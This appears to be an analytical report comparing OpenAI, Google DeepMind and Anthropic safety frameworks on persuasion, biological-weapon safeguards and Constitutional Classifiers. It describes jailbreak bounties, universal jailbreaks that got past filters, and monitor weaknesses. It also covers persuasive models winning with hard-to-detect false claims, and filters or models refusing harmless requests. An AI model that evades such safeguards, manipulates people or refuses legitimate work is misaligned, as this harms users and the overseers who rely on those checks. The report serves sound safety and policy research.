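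*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported reactions the next day. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, called the change "hubris" and said persuasion may be existentially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, thought it was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be a troubling trend if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems came close to posing it.

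Radsch's objection is strongest against the definition of severe harm, because the harms she describes may ruin lives without causing thousands of deaths in any one case. Etzioni offered no evidence about OpenAI's motives. Bogen's point is the hardest to answer. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not have released a sufficiently persuasive model until it reduced the risk, but after April 2025 no level of persuasiveness would prevent a release. OpenAI justified the change by the scope of the framework and the kind of remedy needed, and cited no finding that models were less persuasive than it had feared.

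An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, thought the company's decision to deal with malicious persuasion through its terms of service was reasonable. He said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and that its risk is more amorphous than that of a weapons attack or a cyberattack.

OpenAI's case for monitoring is fairly good for the lower levels of its old persuasion scale. Account monitoring suits influence operations, and if their effects build slowly, investigators have time to act. The case is much weaker at the old Critical level. If a model could talk almost anyone into almost anything, it might also persuade the people who had to repair the damage. Such a model may never exist, but OpenAI's framework is meant for capabilities that do not exist yet.

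The severity argument depends on which harms the definition counts. It counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, but a manipulated election counts only if it leads to one of these. Someone who used a model to incite mass violence could meet the definition, but the main harms OpenAI described in 2023 were to elections and democratic institutions. The 2025 definition does not count those harms on their own. A company can defend that choice, because deaths are easier to count than damage to a democracy and people disagree about which political persuasion is harmful. But the choice is still a judgment about which harms matter, and it rules out persuasion before anyone assesses what models can do.

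### Experiments on people

The largest relevant set of experiments suggests that persuasion can be measured. If so, OpenAI could not justify removing it on the grounds that measurement is impossible. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered studies run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, funded the work and employs several of the researchers.

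In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. A program then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a persuader, either a person or an AI model, without telling them which. After the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, they rated the position again. The AI persuaders included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the human persuaders competed for cash prizes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something neutral.

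The table gives each human group's effect on opinion, in percentage points above the control group, and the AI models' lead over that group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
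| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics by vote and had about eight hours of paid research time each. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap with the AI, but the improvement in the debaters' own results was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

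Speed and volume seem to explain most of the models' advantage over the debaters. The models wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could also barely tell which persuaders had made false claims, and a dishonest campaigner could use both findings.

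The fourth study measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the model by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three studies re-rated their opinions, typically ten months after their conversations. The effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human ones was no longer detectable. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. The follow-up was not preregistered, but it gives some support to OpenAI's fifth criterion, since a change that mostly disappears is hard to call irremediable.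 A campaign could still time its conversations for the week before a vote, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

On OpenAI's 2023 scale, the results put several current models above the typical person, the standard for Medium, but do not show that any has reached High. Hackenburg and colleagues tested paid volunteers who had agreed to a long text conversation with a stranger, and they warn that such attention is hard to get outside a study. They also note that for mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

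Under OpenAI's criterion, tests should closely track the potential for severe harm, but a shift in opinion on a British policy question is only loosely related to the fall of a democracy. Biological tests are similarly removed from the severe harm, because no ethical experiment can let a novice finish a weapon. Persuasion is easier to study in one respect, because researchers can measure its effect on real people by choosing a harmless subject, such as a donation to charity.

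Cost and delay are better objections to experiments on persuasion. OpenAI wants automated tests that it can repeat for frequent releases, and live conversations with thousands of people are slow. But its framework also provides for occasional "deep dives", such as wet-lab studies in biology. If OpenAI is prepared to wait for those, it could also wait for an experiment on persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues published after OpenAI's decision, so OpenAI could not have known their results. But the method was not new. When Goldman and Kahn covered the decision, they mentioned earlier work at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

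OpenAI's treatment of nuclear risk is further evidence that difficulty of measurement was not the main reason it removed persuasion. OpenAI created the Research Categories partly for dangers that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and it put nuclear capabilities in that group. If OpenAI had removed persuasion mainly because it was hard to measure, persuasion would have belonged there too, but OpenAI left it off both lists. OpenAI's own explanation, that persuasion falls outside its definition of severe harm, fits the decision better.

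### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold and the European code

Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction five months later, adding a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its framework on 22 September. The level is still in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. It covers a model that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, so that severe additional harm could reasonably result. The company calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

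Google DeepMind recommends the same level of security against model theft for all three misuse domains. Its reasoning about manipulation is close to OpenAI's. It expects the harm to develop more slowly than in other domains and thinks society can defend itself, so it concludes that very costly security would not be worthwhile. OpenAI used a similar consideration to decide whether to track a risk at all, while Google DeepMind used it to decide how much protection a tracked risk needs. The two companies can therefore track different risks even when they agree about most of the facts.

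Google DeepMind's framework also continues to prioritize biology over other misuse risks. Version 3.1 added a second, lower type of threshold for harm that is significant but not severe, and CBRN is the only misuse domain that has one.

Google DeepMind also tests manipulation on people. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company said it had developed new evaluations with human participants. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) described one such study, which randomly assigned participants to use no AI, a model with no explicit instruction to manipulate, or a model with one. The researchers compared attitudes before and after, observed behaviour, and measured both how often a model tried to manipulate people and how well it succeeded. So at least one developer considers manipulation measurable enough for a provisional threshold,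 although an exploratory threshold commits the company to less than its place beside CBRN and cyber might suggest.

European rules then made manipulation a concern again for every company that follows them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, specifies four systemic risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The outcome was still uncertain in April 2025, when Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried that the latest draft had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

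### What OpenAI's 2026 governance document changed

OpenAI follows the European code, so it had to address manipulation again. In May 2026 it published a separate document for the European and Californian rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers all four of the European risks. The framework describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and includes influence operations and election interference. These are largely the harms OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

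The document also sets a much lower threshold for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework requires thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. It is easier to imagine manipulation meeting the lower threshold, for example through a false rumour that causes a bank run, so OpenAI's argument from severity is weaker here.

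OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for cyber, CBRN and loss of control, and estimates the severity and probability of harm in each. It has no tiers for manipulation, and describes its approach there as exploratory because the subject is so new. That description is odd, since OpenAI published a four-level persuasion scale in 2023. OpenAI might reply that the old levels were guesses, as it admitted then, and that having no tier is better than having a bad one, but Google DeepMind faced the same uncertainty and still published a provisional threshold.

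OpenAI also argues that monitoring after release is often better suited to manipulation than testing before release. The argument has some merit for influence operations, because the harm depends on who receives the messages and how often, which no laboratory test can show in advance. But testing serves a different purpose from monitoring. It could show that a new model is far more persuasive than the last one and that OpenAI's investigators should prepare for more sophisticated campaigns.

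As a result, the European code changed what OpenAI has to discuss more than what it does. The 2026 document's main measure against manipulation is monitoring after release, and OpenAI was already investigating influence operations when it dropped persuasion in 2025. European regulators listed manipulation beside biological weapons, but the document only gives it a heading and adds no capability level at which OpenAI would have to strengthen its protection. This counts against a simple version of the political explanation, in which safeguards follow whatever governments list.

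OpenAI may still revise its position. It was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, but the changes described in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* concern security, monitoring during development and research into how its systems reason. In October it revised the Model Spec, where it had moved part of its persuasion policy. Under the new version, models should help users make their own decisions. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the changes.

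## The 2025 decisions to activate biological safeguards

In mid-2025, all three developers announced that a new model had come close to a threshold for biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July, and Google launched Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models could help a novice make a weapon, though they had not shown that the models could do so. Google's alert works on a similar principle.

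### Claude Opus 4

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had updated its policy to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which called the relevant threshold CBRN-3. The threshold was worded much like today's CB-1, but it covered all CBRN weapons and did not require that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophe. Anthropic set the threshold because it believed such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much.

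The policy required Anthropic to show, after full testing, that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If Anthropic could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold and turn on the ASL-3 protections.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the previous model, had passed this test but had improved on some tasks that stand in for steps in weapons work, so Anthropic decided in advance to protect its next top model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tasks, and that some outside testers found its performance different in kind from that of any model they had tested. In an Anthropic trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon did much better with an unprotected Claude than with only the internet. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, improved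 only modestly, and Anthropic released it under the old protections.

In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said he was worried about "a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh", the Oklahoma City bomber. Kaplan said Anthropic was not certain that the model posed this danger but had not ruled it out.

Under ASL-3, classifiers check conversations with Opus 4 in real time, and slower, more powerful ones look for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for a jailbreak that defeats the real-time classifiers and hires firms to search forums and black markets for others. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model without safeguards. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and the company limits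 how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. These controls also protect against non-biological misuse, because a thief could use an unprotected model for fraud or hacking.

### What ASL-3 covers

The measures against misuse are much narrower than the security controls. Anthropic aimed them only at extended help with a whole CBRN weapons project. It did not try to block single, widely available facts, and gave the chemical formula of sarin as an example.

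This choice follows from Anthropic's threat model. After consulting specialists, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio, the company concluded that a novice would probably need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject. Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. An attacker would then face long interruptions, but this estimate does not rule out that some could get through.

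Anthropic acknowledged that the threat model could be wrong. Someone might get a good plan from a short conversation and then spend months carrying it out without further help from the AI. The company thought this less likely and left it out of its main analysis, although it expected the filters to reduce that risk too.

At first, the real-time classifiers were "focused exclusively on biological weapons", Anthropic said in a footnote to its report on the activation, adding that it was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats. According to AI for Less Suffering's page of extracts, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections*, Anthropic explained in a footnote to the accompanying announcement that it believed biological weapons "account for the vast majority of the risk". In September 2025, Anthropic also said that it had started with biology because of the potential consequences.

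These explanations support the expected-harm account but do not quantify the harm. In its safeguards report, Anthropic wrote that the risk of AI helping people make CBRN weapons "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". The claim that biology makes up most of the risk is therefore a judgement by Anthropic and its advisers, and nobody outside the company can check it against an estimate for chemical weapons.

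Ease of filtering does not explain the choice of biology over chemistry very well. Before the launch, Anthropic already had a working prototype of a classifier for chemical weapons, which it had tested by challenging the public to break it. The prototype had a higher false positive rate than Anthropic wanted for paying customers, but Anthropic could presumably have adapted it, as it did for biology, if it had considered chemical weapons equally urgent.

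### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) warned on 18 June, a month before the company's decision, that coming models would reach its High threshold. It said it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. The threshold covered meaningful help to novices who already have basic relevant training, which is more limited than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that the models might enable people with no scientific background to create dangerous agents.

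ChatGPT agent can browse the web, run code and work through long tasks. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry at launch, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition of High. The table shows some of the results in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), from versions of the model without the usual refusals.

| Test | ChatGPT agent's result | Comparison |
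|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on problems in virology experiments | No better than earlier models | All models beat the human average of 40% |
| 108 questions on errors in laboratory protocols | Best of the models tested | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is rarely written down | Below the experts' joint score of 80% | Above 63%, the mark for the 80th percentile of experts with PhDs |
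| 10 hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 correct | OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5 |

OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with the model. They thought it would be especially useful to graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience, but that beginners would still need practical skill and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. SecureBio's staff were more worried, because they found that the model could combine information from many sources in ways particularly useful to an attacker. Specialists from Signature Science, a firm that works on national security, found that the model gave no significant help with designing new threats.

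None of this evidence shows a sudden jump in capability. OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the High threshold, and each new one improved only slightly. A developer that compared each model only with the one before could pass the threshold without seeing a change large enough to act on. OpenAI decided that several small steps together could amount to High, and that it should apply the safeguards before it was sure they did.

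OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers to dual-use questions. Automated checks covered all of the product's traffic, and OpenAI tuned them to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, even though this meant blocking some harmless ones. Staff could ban users and, in extreme cases, notify the police. OpenAI had already applied early versions of these measures to o3, which was below its High threshold, so it did not have to build a new system for the launch. The safeguards also covered the risk of the model helping experts with known biological threats, which the High threshold does not cover.

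The agent's cyber results were about the same as o3's, and OpenAI judged them to be below its High threshold for cyber. OpenAI had tested both domains and thought a precaution was necessary only for biology.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, covers a version of Gemini that spends longer reasoning about difficult problems. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Google found that Deep Think may have reached the early-warning level for the first CBRN threshold, which concerns significant technical help to people with few resources. The standard model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had not reached any of Google DeepMind's critical capability levels.

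An early warning is a weaker finding than one that a model has reached the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* explains that the company sets an alert threshold to detect when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The company leaves this margin because tests are periodic, and a model can become more capable between them as people find better ways to use it.

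In its launch post, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, Google mentioned "the implementation of planned mitigations for critical capability levels" and directed readers to the model card for details. Google also reported that Deep Think refused harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not say in the post whether the CBRN measures caused those refusals.

### How the rule works

A developer can turn on safeguards when it has shown that a model is dangerous, or when it can no longer show that the model is safe. These two standards differ most when the tests are imprecise.

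Less precise tests make a developer that acts when it cannot rule out danger activate safeguards earlier, and make a developer that waits for proof activate them later. Suppose a perfect test would measure how much a model helps a novice, and a score of 70 or more is dangerous. Real tests can only estimate that score. If the margin of error is 5 points, the first developer will act once its estimate reaches 65, and the second will act at 75. If the margin is 25 points, they will act at 45 and 95.

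The size of the worst case matters too. Suppose safeguards impose a burden equal to 1 unit of harm and, if a model is dangerous, prevent 20 units of harm from one kind of misuse or 1,000 units from another. They are worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5% in the first case or 0.1% in the second. A developer that is 98% sure its model is safe could therefore reasonably release it without safeguards against the first kind of misuse, but not without safeguards against the second.

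Anthropic's written rule included only the uncertainty, and it applied equally to every capability with a threshold, however severe the worst case. The size of the possible harm mattered earlier, when Anthropic decided which capabilities would get a threshold. Version 2.2 had thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic put cyber operations on a separate list of capabilities to investigate, because it did not yet know where the threshold should be and thought defenders might benefit from the same abilities. It left persuasion out of its commitments because it thought the capability was not well enough understood.

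Uncertainty led Anthropic to activate safeguards in biology, but in persuasion it was the reason Anthropic had no threshold that could trigger them. Anthropic can defend this difference on the grounds that in biology it had described a dangerous ability and did not know whether the model had it, while in persuasion it was less sure which ability would be dangerous. But this means a developer has to understand a subject fairly well before it will activate safeguards as a precaution. Biology meets that condition for reasons that have little to do with how likely an attack is, which modestly supports the streetlight explanation.

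Acting early also had a commercial advantage. Anthropic said in its announcement (preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections*) that turning on the higher standard in advance "simplifies model releases". The company had not finished assessing Opus 4, and without the safeguards its policy would have required it to finish before the launch. Delaying the model until the assessment was complete would have been more cautious. Anthropic's approach is still reasonable if the safeguards work, but it made the release depend on their quality rather than on evidence that the model was harmless.

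### Anthropic's review in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 and published an assessment of what the earlier versions had achieved. Anthropic (2026) thought the policy had pushed the company to develop better safeguards, especially classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and that ASL-3 was feasible at a reasonable cost. It also credited the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and noted that some companies now used biological classifiers like its own.

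Anthropic had wanted other companies to copy it, and called this a "race to the top". Some of the similarity between developers' safeguards is the intended result of Anthropic's policy, so the similarity is weak evidence that each developer independently found biology to be the greatest danger.

Anthropic had less success using the thresholds to persuade others. It had hoped that when a model reached one, the evidence would help it convince governments and competitors to act, but models approached the thresholds without clearly passing them. Biology was its main example of this "zone of ambiguity". Claude now passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. The company had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models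 were available by the time such studies finished.

This is a weakness of the rule. A company can decide to protect its own model because it is unsure, but it is harder to ask a competitor to adopt the same safeguards for that reason, and harder still to ask a legislature to require them. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competition and economic growth over safety rules.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what its models can do, how someone could misuse them and how well its safeguards address the danger. One of these reports has a separate chapter on known chemical and biological weapons, in which ASL-3 models still have stronger protections than ASL-2 models.

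The upper threshold also changed, from CBRN-4 to CB-2. CBRN-4 concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes that already had expert teams. CB-2 focuses on replacing rare specialists, which extends the threshold to groups that have money but lack expertise, whether or not a government supports them.

### Whether the precaution has become permanent

In May 2025 Anthropic called its decision provisional. It said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the ASL-3 protections if it found the model was below the threshold. Nine months later it was still using ASL-3 protections for its more capable models and was improving those protections. In September 2026 the company judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, so it no longer needed to cite uncertainty about its most capable model's capabilities to justify the protections. That judgment is weak evidence about whether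 Opus 4 needed them sixteen months earlier.

OpenAI took the same precaution when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It treated the reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry, and again said that it lacked definitive evidence. Google still listed CBRN in its safety report on the later Gemini 3 Pro, as one of four domains in which severe risk from future models may be most likely.

However, biological risk no longer comes first in every launch. OpenAI announced its biological precaution in the introduction to the ChatGPT agent system card. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra instead lists first, among the most important points about the launch, that the model has reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

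The fact that developers kept the biological safeguards does not by itself count against the expected-harm explanation, because the evidence stayed ambiguous while the models improved. Ruling out the risk was at least as hard for each new flagship model as for the last. Developers had also already paid for much of the work on the safeguards, so keeping them cost less than introducing them.

The rule allows a developer to leave a model without the extra protection, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4. But for the most capable models, the precaution has become very hard to reverse. Anthropic's quick tests can no longer show that such a model is safe, and its laboratory studies finish too late to show whether the newest one is. A developer could make the precaution easier to reverse by announcing before a study which result would lead it to relax the safeguards, and for which models. Without such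 a commitment, the safeguards stay in place if the study is inconclusive, or if it finds little uplift in a model that the developer has since replaced.

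## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and why filters suit a narrow subject

The real-time filters that Anthropic turned on with Claude Opus 4 came out of research it had published four months earlier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) showed how to train a filter from a written set of rules, called a constitution. The rules can cover any subject, and Anthropic wrote them for weapons. In 2025 filters looked well suited to that subject, because they could block weapons questions and hardly disturb anyone else. By 2026 they suited biology less well, yet Anthropic filtered biology more heavily than before.

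### How Anthropic builds a filter

Building the filter starts with two lists in plain English, one of what it should block and one of what it should let through. The published example of the first list, for chemical weapons, covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's list of the chemicals it controls most strictly. The second list includes high-school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates the boundary with a recipe for mustard, which the filter should allow, and one for mustard gas, which it should block.

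The list of requests to let through also includes harmful ones, such as those about phishing scams, ransomware, non-consensual deepfakes and school shootings, which Claude's own training is supposed to handle. Sharma and colleagues wanted the chemical filter to learn one subject rather than harm in general, and it performed worse when trained without such examples.

Anthropic gives the rules to a version of its model without safety training, which writes large numbers of prompts in every category and then harmful and harmless answers to them, so nobody has to collect real requests for nerve agents. Another model removes accidental refusals. Software then translates and rephrases the examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the filter learns to recognise the same request in many forms. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless questions from contractors and trains language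 models on the whole collection.

The first version used two filters, one that checked the user's prompt and one that checked Claude's answer as Claude wrote it. The second task is harder because the filter had to assess an incomplete answer. After every token (a word or part of a word), it estimated the chance that the whole answer would turn out to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a set limit. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, harmful details got out before the cut-off in 1.17% of cases.

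Setting the limit is partly a commercial decision. A lower limit catches more attacks but also blocks more chemistry students. Sharma and colleagues looked for the setting that caught the most attacks, subject to constraints that included adding no more than half a percentage point to the refusal rate on a public collection of long conversations.

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic sorted biological requests into three categories: prohibited, clearly permissible, and those that "could be permissible but are also relevant to our threat models". Requests about much of a virologist's daily work probably fall into the third category.

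### What the first version achieved and cost

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered all CBRN weapons. It invited 405 people to break the filter, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. No submission got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of all traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold a product that used it.

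The improved version covered only chemical weapons. Claude alone blocked 14% of a set of artificial jailbreak attempts, and Claude with the filters blocked more than 95%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, an increase that Anthropic said was not statistically significant. The filters raised computing costs by 23.7%.

When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader CBRN rules, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%. This isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figure, which is an increase rather than a rate, and the rules differed in more than breadth. Still, the two figures suggest that a filter produces more false positives as its subject widens.

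In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get answers to eight questions past the chemical filter. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory.

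### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported that testers had found weaknesses in how the earlier design judged prompts and answers separately. The researchers replaced the prompt filter with one that reads each answer together with its prompt. The new system was harder to break but needed 50% more computation.

Anthropic then reduced the computation needed by screening in stages. Claude already produces internal numbers as it writes, and a probe applies a simple formula to them to estimate, with almost no extra computation, whether the exchange is harmful. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a full classifier, and the system used both scores to decide whether to block. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, but the trial ran in the background, so users did not experience these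 refusals.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

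The saving in computing reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* is much more impressive than the saving in refusals. The paper puts the added computing at roughly 1% and reports an 87% fall in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. However, Cunningham and colleagues measured the earlier design's refusal rate at 0.073%, and the fall from that to 0.050% is about a third.

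Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. The single combined filter had two in 226,000, a difference that chance could easily explain. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts outside the bounty programme did find some for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

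OpenAI also screens for biology in two stages, but its first stage sorts conversations by topic, while Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a light filter picks out conversations in high-harm areas, and only those go on to a classifier that uses more compute. OpenAI's launch announcement for ChatGPT agent, quoted in *GPT Agent is standing by*, called the components "always-on classifiers and reasoning monitors".

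Few figures exist on how well OpenAI's monitor works. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside review of the company's system card, gives 84% for the monitor on one set of test questions. Refusal training prevented bad answers to 88% and 97% of the questions in two other sets. The review calls this moderately robust and warns that sophisticated users may well have more success. Because the test sets differ, the figures don't show how much the two layers stop together, or whether OpenAI's monitor is better than Anthropic's.

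OpenAI's design depends on dangerous requests sharing a topic. A virology question is easy to recognise, whoever asks it, so the low-compute filter can rule out nearly everything else. A fraudulent letter, however, may be about a parcel, a pension or a sick relative, so a topic filter for fraud would have to pass most correspondence on for further checks.

### Why a narrow subject helps

Most people never need to know how to purify a nerve agent, so a filter that blocks the question affects few users. Experts had also already defined much of what such a filter should block. Anthropic could base its chemical rules on the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no treaty provides a comparable list of fraudulent sales claims.

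Weapons projects are also long, which gives an imperfect filter many chances to work. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately simple example in which every step of a project must succeed. With an unprotected model, the attacker has a 95% chance of completing each step. With the filter, the attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time, which keeps the chance at 95%, and a partial answer 40% of the time, which lowers it to 50%. The average chance per step is therefore 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

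The filter lowers an attacker's chance of completing a single step only from 95% to 77%. Over 50 steps, the chance of success falls from about 8% (0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times) to about two in a million, which is about 36,000 times less likely. Sharma and colleagues simulated the model and report a median reduction of about 100,000 times. They stress that the model is only an illustration. Real steps aren't independent, and a person who gets a bad answer can ask again. But the model shows why an imperfect filter could be valuable against a weapons project and nearly useless against a scam that needs only one good email.

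OpenAI reasons similarly. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, reports that the company found a successful weapons project would probably require repeated questions over weeks or months, which makes it feasible to detect and stop. Anthropic's estimate of dozens of questions is much the same. The argument is weaker if the individual questions look innocent. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that misuse may not come as one blatant prompt.

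Getting around a filter tends to make the model's answers worse, and a novice also has trouble checking them. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. A novice in biology may not notice a wrong answer until an experiment fails weeks later, whereas someone who asks for malicious code can run it and see at once whether it works.

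Anthropic also expects limited interest in finding jailbreaks for its classifiers, because they cover a small number of uses and customers with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption. Many more people, most of them harmless, would probably want to get past a filter on sexual content or hacking, and they would share what they found.

Several of these advantages disappear in cybersecurity. A company testing whether outsiders could break into its server has to ask a model roughly the same questions the outsiders would. The wording may be identical, and the difference is who owns the server, which a filter can't detect.

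### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model handles 10 million conversations, and in 10 of them someone seeks help with a weapon. A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% will block about 10,000 legitimate conversations. Even if it also catches all 10 dangerous ones, only about one in a thousand blocked conversations will be dangerous. Attackers are so rare that even a very accurate filter can be wrong nearly every time it blocks someone.

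Suppose that in another subject 5% of all traffic, or 500,000 conversations, closely resembles misuse, and the filter cannot distinguish these conversations from the 10 dangerous ones. If the developer blocks everything that looks like misuse, it stops all 10 attackers but also blocks about 500,000 legitimate conversations, 50 times as many as before. If it is willing to block only 10,000 conversations, it can block just 2% of those that look like misuse. It would then catch 2% of the attackers, an average of one per 50 million conversations.

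Real filters do better than this because they can usually tell the two groups apart to some extent. Even a quite good filter, one that blocked 90% of the attackers and only 10% of the legitimate lookalikes, would block 50,000 legitimate conversations to stop nine people.

These sums cover only a filter's drawbacks. Whether those drawbacks are acceptable depends on the harm the filter prevents, as does the decision to activate safeguards at all. Preventing a possible epidemic could justify blocking 500,000 conversations, but even 10,000 would be too many to block to prevent 10 phishing emails.

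### Complaints from biologists

An average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused. Suppose life scientists produce 1% of a model's traffic and all the false positives occur in their conversations. A false-positive rate of 0.05% across all traffic would then be 5% for life scientists, or one conversation in 20.

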